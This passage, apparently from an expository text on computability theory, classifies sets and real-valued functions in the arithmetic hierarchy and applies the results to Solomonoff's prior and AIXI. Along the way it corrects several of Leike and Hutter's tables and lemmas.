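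∃f ∀x ∀s ∀t ∃u [¬(Halt(e, x, s) and Halt(f, x, t)) and (Halt(e, x, u) or Halt(f, x, u))].

There are three blocks and the first is ∃, so the set is Σ3. Following Terwijn, we call it COMP.

### One set, two counts

Because a count is only an upper bound, two definitions of the same set can give different levels. Consider the programs that never produce two different outputs. Let Out(e, x, s, c) be the computable relation that program e halts on x within s steps with output c. One natural definition is that some number c is the only output:

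∃c ∀x ∀s ∀d (Out(e, x, s, d) → d = c).

This is Σ2. Hofstra compares the outputs with each other instead:

∀x ∀x′ ∀s ∀s′ ∀d ∀d′ (Out(e, x, s, d) and Out(e, x′, s′, d′) → d = d′).

This is Π1, and it defines the same set, including the programs that never halt at all. The first count was therefore one level too high. (An exercise in the same notes asks for translations both ways between TOT and the set of programs that code a constant function. They exist only if "constant" also requires the program to halt on every input, which raises the level to Π2.)

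Some sets have no single best definition. Hofstra also considers the programs that halt on every input and whose outputs all stay below some bound. The first condition is ∀∃ and the second is ∃∀. Their conjunction becomes Σ3 if we move an ∃ out first and Π3 if we move a ∀ out first, so the set is Δ3. Each run of the procedure gives only a Σ or a Π level, so we need two runs, one giving Σ3 and the other Π3, to show this.

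### Lower bounds

A computable translation can show that a set lies outside a level, which counting quantifiers cannot do. Any set that translates into a Σ2 set is itself Σ2, so if a set that is not Σ2 translates into B, then B is not Σ2 either.

For TOT, the set of programs that halt on every input, the proof is short, and Simpson gives it in full. Let A be any Π2 set, with

x ∈ A ⇔ ∀y ∃z R(x, y, z)

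for a computable relation R. For each x, let h(x) be the code of the following program: on input y, test R(x, y, 0), R(x, y, 1), R(x, y, 2) and so on, and halt at the first one that holds. This program halts on y exactly when ∃z R(x, y, z), so it halts on every input exactly when x is in A. A machine can write this program without running it, so h is computable and translates A into TOT. Since A was any Π2 set, TOT is Π2-hard, and since TOT is itself Π2, it is Π2-complete. If TOT were Σ2, every Π2 set would be Σ2 as well, but the complement of 0″ is Π2 and not Σ2. The count for TOT is therefore exact.

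As an example of the translation, let A be the set of numbers x for which there are infinitely many primes p with p + x also prime. On input y, program h(x) searches for such a p greater than y and halts if it finds one. Program h(1) halts only on inputs 0 and 1, where it finds p = 2. Program h(2) halts on every input exactly when there are infinitely many twin primes, which is an open problem.

A small change to h shows that FIN, the set of programs that halt on only finitely many inputs, is Σ2-hard. On input y, the program now halts only after finding a witness z for every number up to y. If x is not in A, some number has no witness, and the program runs forever on that input and all larger ones. So h still maps members of A to TOT, but it now maps non-members to FIN.

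Once we have one hard set, further lower bounds often take a line. If f is a fixed program that halts everywhere, sending e to ⟨e, f⟩ translates TOT into the pairs of programs that halt on the same inputs, so that set is Π2-complete. The programs that halt everywhere with bounded outputs need two translations:

- Send e to a program that runs e on its input and then outputs 0. The new program halts everywhere with bounded outputs exactly when e is in TOT.
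- Send e to a program that, on input s, outputs how many of the inputs below s make program e halt within s steps. This program always halts, and its outputs are bounded exactly when e is in FIN.

The set is thus both Π2-hard and Σ2-hard. It is neither Σ2 nor Π2, and Δ3 is its exact level.

COMP is Σ3-complete, a result Terwijn credits to Rogers and Mostowski. The translation for COMP takes more work. Let A be a Σ3 set, with x ∈ A ⇔ ∃i ∀y ∃z R(x, i, y, z). Given x, a machine lists the members of a set W. At each stage, let a₀ < a₁ < a₂ < … be the numbers it has not yet listed. For every i, the machine looks for a witness z for y = 0, then for y = 1, and so on. Each time it finds the next witness for some i, it adds the current aᵢ to W. If i turns up in K, it also adds the current aᵢ once.

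If x is in A, then for some i the search never gets stuck, so the machine removes the number in position i infinitely often. At most i numbers remain outside W, so W is decidable. If x is not in A, the number in each position changes only finitely often, and infinitely many numbers remain outside W. If W were decidable in this case, one could compute the final aᵢ for any i, run the construction until that number reaches position i, and check whether i has turned up in K. It can't turn up later, because that would remove aᵢ. So K would be decidable, which it isn't. Hence W is decidable exactly when x is in A. The same translation shows that "program e halts on all but finitely many inputs" is Σ3-complete.

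In place of the step for K, Terwijn's proof puts every member of a fixed *simple* set into W. A simple set is a c.e. set whose complement is infinite but contains no infinite c.e. set. As printed, this can go wrong. Suppose the simple set contains all the even numbers, but they enter W slowly. The searches can then remove the odd numbers one by one, from higher and higher positions, with each search getting stuck after a few steps. W ends up containing every number, which makes it decidable even though x is not in A. The theorem still holds because the version with K avoids this problem.

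### Reading "Δ3, Π2-hard" and "Π2 \ Δ2"

Leike and Hutter use both notations in their tables on AIXI and Solomonoff prediction. In "Δ3, Π2-hard", the first entry is an upper bound and the second is a lower bound. A set with this label is not Σ2, but it may or may not be Π2. The label fits both TOT, which is Π2, and the set of programs that halt on every input with bounded outputs, which is not.

"Π2 \ Δ2", read "Π2 minus Δ2", means that the set is Π2 but not Δ2, and hence not Σ2. This fixes its place in the diagram of levels. The set need not be Π2-hard, because a set can lie properly inside a level without being complete for it. Post's simple set shows this for Σ1. Its construction runs all programs side by side and, for each program e, adds the first number greater than 2e on which e is seen to halt, if there is one. Only programs with codes below e can contribute a number up to 2e, so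 at least e + 1 of the numbers from 0 to 2e stay out, and the complement is infinite. But any program that halts on infinitely many inputs has one of those inputs in the set, so the complement contains no infinite c.e. set. The complement is therefore not c.e. itself, and the simple set is in Σ1 \ Δ1.

Suppose, for contradiction, that h translates K into the simple set S. Given any finite list L of numbers outside S, we can write a program p that halts on x exactly when h(x) is on L. If p halted on its own code, p would be in K, so h(p) would be in S. But h(p) would also be on L, and so outside S. So p does not halt on its own code, and h(p) is a number outside S that is not yet on L. A machine could start with the empty list and repeat this step, adding h(p) each time, to list infinitely many numbers outside S. This is impossible because S is simple, so S is not Σ1-complete. Simpson sets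 the generalization to every Σn as an exercise. According to Terwijn, most naturally defined sets are complete for some level, but the theory of randomness supplies natural exceptions.

A set either belongs to a level or it doesn't, so a gap between its upper and lower bounds is a gap in what people have proved. For example, Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), lists AIXI as "Δ3, Σ1-hard". A set with these bounds could be as simple as K or as hard as any set in Δ3, so its exact level remains open. Narrowing the gap requires either a simpler definition or a translation from a harder set.

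A classification can be exact even when its upper and lower bounds name different levels. No set is complete for Δ3, by the same argument as for Δ2, so "Δ3, Δ3-hard" can never appear in a table. Some objects, such as policies, also cannot occupy every level. A *policy* is a function that gives the agent's next action after each history of past actions and observations. Leike and Hutter observe that if "the policy picks action a after history h" is a Π2 condition, it is also Σ2, since it holds exactly when the policy picks none of the finitely many other actions. A Π2 policy is therefore Δ2, and a Π2-hard set cannot be Δ2. So "Δ3, Π2-hard" is exact for a policy, because the policy must lie in Δ3 and in neither Σ2 nor Π2. "Δ3, Σ1-hard" leaves open whether the policy is Δ2.

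A table's caption may also contain a quantifier over universal machines, which are machines that can run every program. Solomonoff prediction and AIXI both depend on which universal machine is chosen. The upper bounds hold for every choice, but Leike and Hutter prove some of the lower bounds only for specific universal machines. In such an entry, "Π2-hard" means that the set is Π2-hard for at least one universal machine, and its level could be lower for another.

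### The level depends on what counts as input

A single yes-or-no question, such as whether program 17 halts on every input or whether there are infinitely many twin primes, is computable. Either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which one does. Only an infinite family of questions can have a level above the computable, and that level depends on what varies within the family.

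In "programs e and f halt on the same inputs", both programs vary, and the level is Π2. If we fix f and let only e vary, the level depends on f:

| Fixed program f halts on | Question about e | Exact level |
|---|---|---|
| no input | does e never halt? | Π1 |
| input 0 only | does e halt on 0 and nowhere else? | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 |
| every input | is e in TOT? | Π2 |

Fixing an input can lower the level but cannot raise it, because e ↦ ⟨e, f⟩ translates the restricted question into the general one.

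A result holds *uniformly* if one machine can carry out the construction for all inputs. For example, a machine can take programs e and f and write a program that halts exactly where e or f does, so the union of two c.e. sets is c.e. uniformly. Terwijn gives an example where uniformity fails. Every finite set has a complete list of its members, but no machine can produce that list from a program that halts on exactly those members. For any e, a machine can write a program that halts on input e if e is in K and halts on nothing else. That program halts on at most one input, so a machine that could list the inputs it halts on would decide K by checking whether the list is empty.

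Agents with a fixed lifetime raise the same issue. If an agent acts for only m steps and has finitely many possible actions and observations, it can meet only finitely many histories. Its best policy is then a finite table, and some program contains that table. So for each m the best policy is computable, however hard the environment is to predict, but the function from m to the table may not be computable. Suppose the agent chooses between actions a and b once, and b is better exactly when its lifetime m is in K. Each table has a single entry, but a machine that computed the table from m would decide K. For this reason, Leike and Hutter classify finite-lifetime AIXI as a function that takes the lifetime as an input. They encode it as a set of triples of lifetime, history and action, and prove that it is not computable for any universal machine. With an infinite lifetime, pairs of history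 and action are enough, because a single policy must cover infinitely many histories.

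## How can a function with real values have a level?

Solomonoff prediction returns probabilities, and AIXI ranks its actions by expected reward. Probabilities and expected rewards are real numbers, but the hierarchy classifies only sets of natural numbers. To give a real-valued function f a level, we replace it with its *cut set*, the set of pairs (x, q) with q rational and f(x) > q. Each pair can be coded as a natural number, so the hierarchy can be applied to the cut set. The cut set also determines f, because f(x) is the least upper bound of the rationals q paired with x.

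The input x must be something a number can encode, such as a string or a history. This is enough for Solomonoff prediction, which has discrete inputs and real outputs, as a comment on the forum post *the arithmetic hierarchy of real functions* points out.

A single yes-or-no question is always computable, but a single real number may not be, because q still varies. *Subshifts on groups and computable analysis* (2025) gives the example

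c = the sum of 2⁻ᵉ over all e in the halting set K.

A machine that lists K can add 2⁻ᵉ whenever e appears, and its total approaches c from below. If a machine could also approach c from above, it could decide K. To test e, it would wait until its upper and lower bounds for c were less than 2⁻ᵉ apart. If e had not appeared by then, it never would, because adding 2⁻ᵉ would raise the lower bound above the upper bound.

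### Four ways to approximate

A machine can only print rational approximations of a real number. Let φ(x, k) be the k-th approximation of f(x), where φ is a computable function. The usual definitions differ in what φ tells us about the error:

- f is *estimable* if some φ satisfies |f(x) − φ(x, k)| < 1/k for all x and all k ≥ 1.
- f is *lower semicomputable* if, for some φ, the values φ(x, 1), φ(x, 2), … never decrease and converge to f(x).
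- f is *upper semicomputable* if, for some φ, they never increase and converge to f(x).
- f is *limit computable* if, for some φ, they converge to f(x).

For an estimable function, we can choose a precision in advance and stop when we reach it. For a lower semicomputable function, every output is a lower bound, but we never know how far below the true value it lies. For a limit computable function, the current output may be too high or too low by any amount. Many authors call estimable functions "computable". *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) avoids that word for these functions because it is ambiguous.

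A function is estimable exactly when it is both lower and upper semicomputable, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses this as the definition. If φ estimates f, then φ(x, k) − 1/k is always a lower bound on f(x), and the largest such bound found so far never decreases and converges to f(x). Similarly, the smallest value of φ(x, k) + 1/k found so far never increases and converges to f(x) from above. Conversely, given approximations from both sides, a machine can run them until they differ by less than the allowed error. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* adds that an integer-valued estimable function is computable in the ordinary sense, since an error below 1/2 determines the integer.

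Lower semicomputable functions are exactly those whose cut set is Σ1. If φ approaches f from below, then

f(x) > q ⇔ ∃k φ(x, k) > q.

Conversely, a machine that lists the cut set can output, for each x, the largest q found so far. Leike and Hutter extend this idea to every level by calling f *Σn-computable*, *Πn-computable* or *Δn-computable* if its cut set is Σn, Πn or Δn. By Post's theorem, f is Σn-computable exactly when a machine with oracle 0⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ can approximate f from below.

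They also give a table that relates these notions to the levels of two sets, one for each direction of the inequality. It appears in both of their 2015 papers and again in Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, the manuscript of an article that *Theoretical Computer Science* published in 2018:

| f is | {(x, q) : f(x) > q} | {(x, q) : f(x) < q} |
|---|---|---|
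| computable | Δ1 | Δ1 |
| lower semicomputable | Σ1 | Π1 |
| upper semicomputable | Π1 | Σ1 |
| limit computable | Δ2 | Δ2 |
| Δn-computable | Δn | Δn |
| Σn-computable | Σn | Πn |
| Πn-computable | Πn | Σn |

### When the value equals the threshold

Some entries of this table fail if f(x) can be exactly q. Let f(e) = 2⁻ᵗ if program e, started on its own code, halts at step t, and let f(e) = 0 if it never halts. This function is estimable, because we can get within 1/k of f(e) by running the program for s steps, where 2⁻ˢ < 1/k. If it has halted, we output the exact value. Otherwise we output 0, which is off by less than 2⁻ˢ. But f(e) > 0 exactly when e is in K, so the cut set is not computable, or even Π1, although f is upper semicomputable.

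The error can also reach the second level. Let h(e) = 2⁻ⁿ if program e halts on exactly n inputs, and h(e) = 0 if it halts on infinitely many. As a machine finds more inputs on which e halts, its approximation of h(e) goes down, so h is upper semicomputable and hence limit computable. But h(e) > 0 exactly when e is in FIN, the Σ2-complete set of programs that halt on only finitely many inputs. So the cut set of h is neither Π1 nor Δ2.

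The failure comes from the strict inequality. If φ approaches f from above, then

f(x) ≥ q ⇔ ∀k φ(x, k) ≥ q,

which is a Π1 condition. With > on both sides the equivalence breaks down, because the approximations may all lie above q while their limit is q. To express f(x) > q we need a margin, that is, a rational r between q and f(x):

f(x) > q ⇔ ∃r ∀k (r > q and φ(x, k) ≥ r).

The margin costs one quantifier, so the condition is Σ2. The other cases are similar, and the levels that hold for every function of each kind are:

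| f is | f(x) > q | f(x) ≥ q | f(x) < q | f(x) ≤ q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| estimable | Σ1 | Π1 | Σ1 | Π1 |
| lower semicomputable | Σ1 | Π2 | Σ2 | Π1 |
| upper semicomputable | Σ2 | Π1 | Σ1 | Π2 |
| limit computable | Σ2 | Π2 | Σ2 | Π2 |

None of these levels can be lowered in general, because for every entry at least one of the functions f, −f, h and 1 − h gives a set that is complete for that level. For example, 1 − h is lower semicomputable, and 1 − h(e) ≥ 1 exactly when program e halts on infinitely many inputs, which is a Π2-complete condition.

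The Σ entries of Leike and Hutter's table are correct for strict inequalities, but the Π entries are guaranteed only for "≥" and "≤". If f never takes a rational value, "f(x) > q" and "f(x) ≥ q" are the same condition, and the whole table is correct. If f is estimable, we can always make its values irrational by adding a constant. By Cantor's diagonal argument, a machine can compute a real number c that differs from q − f(x) for every x and every rational q. Then f + c never takes a rational value, and its cut set is computable.

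The problem also disappears for a single real number c. The sets {q : c > q} and {q : c ≥ q} differ by at most one rational, and adding or removing one member of a set never changes its level. A function with infinitely many inputs can have a separate borderline case for each input x, and there may be no algorithm that decides which inputs have one.

Reading Leike and Hutter as defining computability by the cut set would not save the table's right-hand column. Under that definition f is not computable, but −f is, because the answer to "is −f(e) > q?" is always no for q ≥ 0, and a finite run of program e decides it for q < 0. This asymmetry is inconvenient, and the right-hand column still fails for −f, because −f(e) < 0 is again the condition that e is in K.

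Defining the levels by approximation is safer. Under this definition, f is Δn-computable if a machine with oracle 0⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ can estimate it, and Πn-computable if f(x) ≥ q is a Πn condition. The definition of Σn-computable stays the same. Δ1-computable then means estimable, and Δ2-computable means limit computable, by the limit lemma. Leike and Hutter mention an alternative only in a footnote of the journal version, where they write that their results also hold for "a slightly different definition of computability". They don't spell out that definition but refer to Manlio Valenti's 2016 master's thesis.

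The distinction matters for lower bounds because the cut set of h is not Δ2, yet an ordinary machine can approximate h. To prove that no machine can approximate a function, it helps to have a gap in the function's values. Suppose that g(x) is at least 2/3 for every x in a set A and at most 1/3 for every other x. If a machine could approximate g in the limit, then checking at each stage whether the approximation to g(x) exceeds 1/2 would eventually settle on the right answer about whether x is in A. So if A is not Δ2, g is not limit computable.

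### From analysis to quantifiers

Definitions of priors and values use suprema, infima, limits and sums rather than quantifiers. We classify these functions by translating the operations into quantifiers one at a time, from the outside in.

| Operation | Quantifier | Form of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| supremum over k | ∃k | "greater than q" |
| infimum over k | ∀k | "at least q" |
| limit over k | ∀m ∃k ≥ m, or ∃m ∀k ≥ m | "at least q", or "greater than q" |
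| maximum or minimum of finitely many terms | none | either |

A supremum exceeds q exactly when some term does, since otherwise q would be an upper bound. An infimum (the greatest lower bound) is at least q exactly when every term is. The maximum of finitely many terms exceeds q when the first term does, or the second, and so on, and "or" adds no quantifier. The same is true of a minimum, with "and" in place of "or".

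If a sequence a₁, a₂, … converges, there are two ways to express its limit. The limit is at least q if, for every r < q, there are arbitrarily late terms above r:

∀r < q ∀m ∃k ≥ m (a_k > r).

The limit is greater than q if, for some r > q, all the terms from some point on are at least r:

∃r > q ∃m ∀k ≥ m (a_k ≥ r).

In both formulas the quantifier over the margin r merges with the quantifier over m, so it doesn't raise the level. The two conditions are equivalent apart from the borderline case, so we can use whichever form merges better with the quantifier inside the inequality. If each term is lower semicomputable, "a_k > r" contains an ∃, which merges with the last quantifier of the ∀∃ form, so the limit is Π2-computable. The ∃∀ form would give ∃∀∃, which is one level higher. If each term is upper semicomputable, "a_k ≥ r" contains a ∀, and the ∃∀ form gives Σ2. If the terms are estimable,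 both forms are available at the second level, as we would expect from the limit lemma.

For example, let u(e, m) be 1 if program e halts on every input below m, and 0 otherwise. For each m, a machine can start with 0 and change to 1 once e has halted on all these inputs, so u is lower semicomputable. The limit over m is 1 if e halts on every input, meaning e is in TOT, and 0 otherwise. So the limit exceeds 1/2 exactly when e is in TOT. TOT is Π2-complete, so the ∀∃ form gives the exact level. The limit is always 0 or 1, so the threshold of 1/2 causes no trouble here.

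We can choose between the two forms only if we know that the sequence converges. Otherwise, we have to say whether we mean the upper limit, which takes the ∀∃ form, or the lower limit, which takes the ∃∀ form. The limit of a sequence that never decreases is its supremum and needs only ∃, while the limit of a sequence that never increases needs only ∀, so it helps to check whether a sequence is monotone before counting quantifiers. In the example, u(e, m) never increases with m, and the formula is just ∀m ∃k, where k is the number of steps allowed.

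Zheng and Weihrauch built a hierarchy of real numbers directly out of these operations. As *Arithmetic Complexity of Solutions of the Dirichlet Problem* (2026) presents it, a real number is Σn if it has the form

sup over m₁, inf over m₂, sup over m₃, … of r(m₁, …, mₙ),

with n alternating operations and a computable family r of rational numbers. It is Πn if it has a similar form that starts with an infimum. This matches the quantifier count. For instance, if c is the supremum over m of the infimum over k of r(m, k), then

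c > q ⇔ ∃m ∃p ∀k (p > q and r(m, k) ≥ p),

where the margin p again merges with the ∃ in front of it. *Computability of extender sets in multidimensional subshifts* (2024) notes that one can define the same hierarchy by counting alternating limits that start from the computable numbers.

### Sums, products and quotients

If f and g are lower semicomputable, so is f + g, because adding their nondecreasing approximations gives a nondecreasing approximation to f + g. The same argument works for products if f and g are never negative, and *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) states both facts in one lemma. The sign condition is necessary. Let g(x) be 1 if x is in K and 0 otherwise. Then g is lower semicomputable, but its product with the constant −1 is not. If it were, the condition "the product is greater than −1/2" would be Σ1, but this condition holds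 exactly when x is outside K, and the complement of K is not Σ1.

An infinite sum is a limit of finite sums, so it could in principle cost two quantifiers. If no term is negative, the finite sums never decrease and the limit is a supremum. Suppose that one machine lower semicomputes all the terms f₀(x), f₁(x), f₂(x), … and that φᵢ(x, k) is its k-th approximation of fᵢ(x), starting from a value of at least 0. Then the sum exceeds q exactly when

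∃n ∃k (φ₀(x, k) + … + φₙ(x, k) > q),

and the two quantifiers merge into one. So a weighted mixture of infinitely many lower semicomputable functions is lower semicomputable if the weights and functions are never negative and the weights are lower semicomputable too. With terms of both signs, the finite sums may go up and down, and we are back to a general limit.

In subtraction and division, increasing one of the inputs can lower the result. A quotient, for example, falls when its denominator increases. Suppose the approximations of f(x) go from 1/4 to 1/2 and those of g(x) from 1/2 to 3/4. If the denominator changes first, the quotient goes from 1/2 down to 1/3 and then up to 2/3, so its current value isn't guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound. But if g(x) is positive, the quotient of the approximations still converges to f(x)/g(x), so the quotient of two lower semicomputable functions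 is limit computable.

In terms of quantifiers, let f be nonnegative and g positive, and let φ and ψ approximate them from below. For q ≥ 0, the condition f(x)/g(x) > q means that f(x) > q·g(x), so there is a rational between the two sides:

∃r ∃k ∀m (φ(x, k) > r and q·ψ(x, m) ≤ r).

This is Σ2. For "at least q", every lower bound on q·g(x) must also be a lower bound on f(x):

∀m ∀r ∃k (r < q·ψ(x, m) → φ(x, k) > r).

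This condition is Π2. The two conditions agree away from the threshold, as they should for a Δ2 function. Leike and Hutter give a shorter pair of formulas for conditional probabilities, without the margin r, which are correct unless the quotient equals q.

A quotient can lie above both kinds of semicomputable function. Let each input be a program e with a tag b, as in the set that separated Δ2 from the levels below it. For b = 0, let the numerator be 2 if e is in K and 1 otherwise, and let the denominator be 1. For b = 1, swap the numerator and denominator. The numerator and denominator are then both lower semicomputable. With tag 0, the quotient is greater than 3/2 exactly when e is in K, and with tag 1, it is greater than 3/4 exactly when e is outside K. So the quotient is neither lower nor upper semicomputable, and it never equals either threshold.

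The estimable and limit computable functions do not have this difficulty. *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients Necessarily Admit Non-Computable Solutions* (2026) records the contrast for single numbers: all four arithmetic operations keep computable numbers computable, but not all of them keep semicomputable numbers semicomputable. Leike and Hutter state a lemma for functions at every level. If f and g are Δn-computable, then so are f + g, f − g, f · g, the quotient f/g if g is never 0, and the logarithm of f if f is always positive. Their proof for quotients bounds the error. If the approximations of f(x) and g(x) are both within ε of the true values, and ε < |g(x)|, then the quotient is off by less than

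ε · (|g(x)| + |f(x)|) / ((|g(x)| − ε) · |g(x)|),

which goes to 0 with ε.

The lemma holds if "Δn-computable" means that a machine with oracle 0⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ can estimate the function, but it fails if we take the definition by cut sets literally. For example, let f(p) be −2⁻ᵗ if program p halts after t steps, and 0 if p never halts. Both f and the constant 0 have computable cut sets, but the difference 0 − f does not. Leike and Hutter write out the proof only for n > 1, but counting the steps of programs with oracle 0⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ gives the same counterexample at level n.

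The lemma also states that for Δn-computable f and g, the condition f(x) > g(y) is Σn. In the journal version, Leike and Hutter prove this by looking for a rational q with g(y) < q and q ≤ f(x), and they take both conditions to be Δn by assumption. For estimable functions, "q ≤ f(x)" is guaranteed only to be Π1, and putting ∃q in front of it would give Σ2. Replacing "≤" with "<" repairs the proof, because there is a rational strictly between g(y) and f(x) whenever f(x) > g(y), and both strict conditions are Σn.

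It follows that f(x) ≤ g(y) is Πn, and so is f(x) = g(y), which holds when f(x) ≤ g(y) and g(y) ≤ f(x). Even for n = 1, neither condition is decidable in general. If two estimable values differ, a machine can detect this by computing both precisely enough, but if they are equal, it may never confirm that.

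## Where does Solomonoff prediction fall?

Solomonoff prediction uses a function M that gives each finite string a probability. A machine can approximate M from below, so M is Σ1. Prediction uses ratios of values of M, and these ratios are only limit computable. One common way of repairing a defect in M raises the classification by a full level.

### The prior M

A *monotone machine* reads its input and writes its output one bit at a time, from left to right. It cannot reread input bits or erase output bits. Its output may be finite or infinite. A monotone machine U is *universal* if for every monotone machine T there is a code word σ such that, on any input that begins with σ, U prints what T prints on the rest of that input.

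Let fair coin tosses supply the input of U. *Solomonoff's prior* M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. In terms of programs,

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all p such that U has read exactly p when it finishes printing x.

Here |p| is the length of p, and 2^(−|p|) is the probability that the coin tosses begin with p, so shorter programs have more weight. Leike and Hutter write the sum over all p for which U's output begins with x. Taken literally, that sum is infinite, because it includes every extension of each such p, and the extensions of any given length have the same total weight as p.

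After the string x, Solomonoff's method gives the continuation y the conditional probability M(xy | x) = M(xy)/M(x). M(x) is never 0, because some program prints x.

After any string x, M's probabilities for the two possible next symbols add up to less than 1, because some programs print x and then nothing more. A *semimeasure* is a function ν from strings to numbers between 0 and 1 such that ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1) for every x. It is a *measure* if equality always holds and the empty string ε has the value 1. M is therefore a semimeasure but not a measure. The difference M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1), called the *semimeasure loss* at x, is the probability that U prints x and nothing more. Wyeth and Hutter describe two ways to understand this loss, either as a real chance that the sequence ends after x or as a defect of certain programs, which stop making predictions although the sequence goes on.

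M learns every computable sequence. Let z = z₁z₂z₃… be such a sequence. Some monotone machine ignores its input and prints z, and U simulates this machine after some code word σ, so M(z₁…z_t) ≥ 2^(−|σ|) for every t. The values M(z₁…z_t) never increase with t, so they converge to a positive limit. The conditional probability of the next symbol, M(z₁…z_{t+1})/M(z₁…z_t), therefore converges to 1. More generally, M *dominates* every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, which means that M(x) ≥ w·ν(x) for some constant w > 0 and all x.

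### Three repairs

No algorithm can pick out the programs that print forever, which would be the natural ones to keep if the loss is a defect. For any ordinary program e, let T_e be the monotone machine that ignores its input and prints a 0 once e has halted on input 0, another 0 once e has halted on input 1, and so on. T_e prints forever exactly when e is in TOT, the Π2-complete set of programs that halt on every input. An algorithm that recognized the machines with infinite output would therefore decide TOT.

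*Solomonoff normalization* leaves the programs alone and rescales the predictions at each step. It sets M_norm(ε) = 1 and

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

for each symbol a. The result is a measure, and it keeps the ratio between the two continuations of x.

The *measure mixture* M̄ removes the programs with finite output, but only in the limit. Let S(x, n) be the sum of M(xy) over all strings y of length n, which is the probability that U prints x and at least n more symbols. Then

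M̄(x) = the limit of S(x, n) as n grows.

A program that outputs only finitely many symbols drops out of S(x, n) once n is large enough, so M̄(x) is the probability that the output is infinite and begins with x. M̄(x) equals the sum of M̄ over the one-symbol extensions of x, but M̄(ε) is less than 1. Dividing M̄ by the constant M̄(ε) therefore normalizes it and gives a measure M̄_norm.

A small machine shows how the four versions differ. If its first input bit is 0, it prints a single 0 and then nothing more. On inputs that begin with 10 it prints 0s forever, and on inputs that begin with 11 it prints 1s forever.

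| Version | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Probability of 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| M_norm | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| M̄ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| M̄_norm | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The inputs that begin with 0 count towards M_norm(0) because they produce the first symbol, but not towards M̄(0), because they never produce a second. Computing M̄(0) requires knowing how a run continues forever, which adds the extra quantifier.

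Leike and Hutter classify the four versions as follows. As in the previous section, we read the entries as statements about approximation, so "Δ2" means limit computable.

| Version | Unconditional | Conditional | Lower bounds proved by Leike and Hutter for |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Σ1, not Δ1 | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 | every universal machine |
| M_norm | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 | Δ2, neither Σ1 nor Π1 | every universal machine |
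| M̄ | Π2, not Δ2 | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 | one specially built machine |
| M̄_norm | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 | Δ3, neither Σ2 nor Π2 | one specially built machine |

An ordinary machine can thus approximate the predictions of M and M_norm in the limit, but not those of M̄ or M̄_norm when they are defined using the special machine. Normalizing M does not reduce its accuracy, because M_norm(x) is always at least M(x), so M_norm also dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

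### Why M is Σ1 but not computable

To approximate M(x), we run U on all inputs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) whenever it finishes printing x after reading exactly p. Let φ(x, k) be the total from programs of length at most k that do this within k steps. Then φ is computable, its values never decrease as k grows, and

M(x) > q ⇔ ∃k φ(x, k) > q.

So M is lower semicomputable.

The proof that M is not estimable constructs a sequence by repeatedly choosing the symbol that is less likely under M. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's thesis, credits the idea to Shane Legg. Suppose M were estimable. Then its conditional probabilities would be estimable too, because the denominators are positive. After choosing z₁, …, z_{t−1}, a machine could estimate the probability that the next symbol is 1, with an error below 1/10. It sets z_t = 0 if the estimate is greater than 1/2, and z_t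 = 1 otherwise. Either way, the chosen symbol has conditional probability below 0.6, so M(z₁…z_t) < 0.6^t, which goes to 0. But z is computable, so M(z₁…z_t) can't fall below some fixed w > 0, which is a contradiction.

Leike and Hutter compare the exact conditional probability with 1/2, which a machine may be unable to do when the two are equal. The tolerance of 1/10 avoids this problem.

The argument uses only the fact that, for each computable sequence, the probabilities M assigns to its initial segments have a positive lower bound. So no estimable semimeasure has this property. Every lower semicomputable measure ν is estimable, because the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so lower bounds on the probabilities of the other strings give an upper bound on ν(x). Upper semicomputable measures are estimable for the same reason. Since M_norm(x) ≥ M(x), M_norm also has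 the property and is not estimable. Because it is a measure, it is therefore neither lower nor upper semicomputable.

Wyeth and Hutter remark that there seems to be no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability, let alone a lower semicomputable one. The adversarial sequence shows that no redistribution can be lower semicomputable if it never lowers a value of M. The same argument shows that no machine can list programs for all estimable measures without also listing some semimeasures that lose probability. If one could, a weighted mixture of the listed measures would be a lower semicomputable measure, and hence estimable, and its probabilities along each computable sequence would have a positive lower bound.

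### Conditional M

M(xy | x) is limit computable because it is a quotient of two lower semicomputable functions with a positive denominator. But a newly found program can move the estimate φ(xy, k)/φ(x, k) in either direction. For example, suppose that on a toy machine the programs 000 and 10 print xy, the program 01 prints only x, and all other inputs print nothing. If we find these programs in the order 000, 01, 10, the estimate goes from 1 to 1/3 and then to 3/5.

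| Programs found | Estimate of M(xy) | Estimate of M(x) | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 000, 01 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 000, 01, 10 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 3/5 |

A program that prints xy raises both the numerator and the denominator, while one that prints x followed by something other than y raises only the denominator.

Leike and Hutter express the condition M(xy | x) > q by two formulas. With the denominator multiplied out, and for q ≥ 0, the Π2 form is

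∀ℓ ∃k φ(xy, k) > q · φ(x, ℓ),

and the Σ2 form is

∃k ∃m ∀ℓ ≥ m φ(xy, k) > q · φ(x, ℓ).

If M(xy) is greater than q·M(x), some φ(xy, k) exceeds q·M(x), so both formulas hold. If M(xy) is less than q·M(x), then q·φ(x, ℓ) eventually exceeds M(xy), so both fail.

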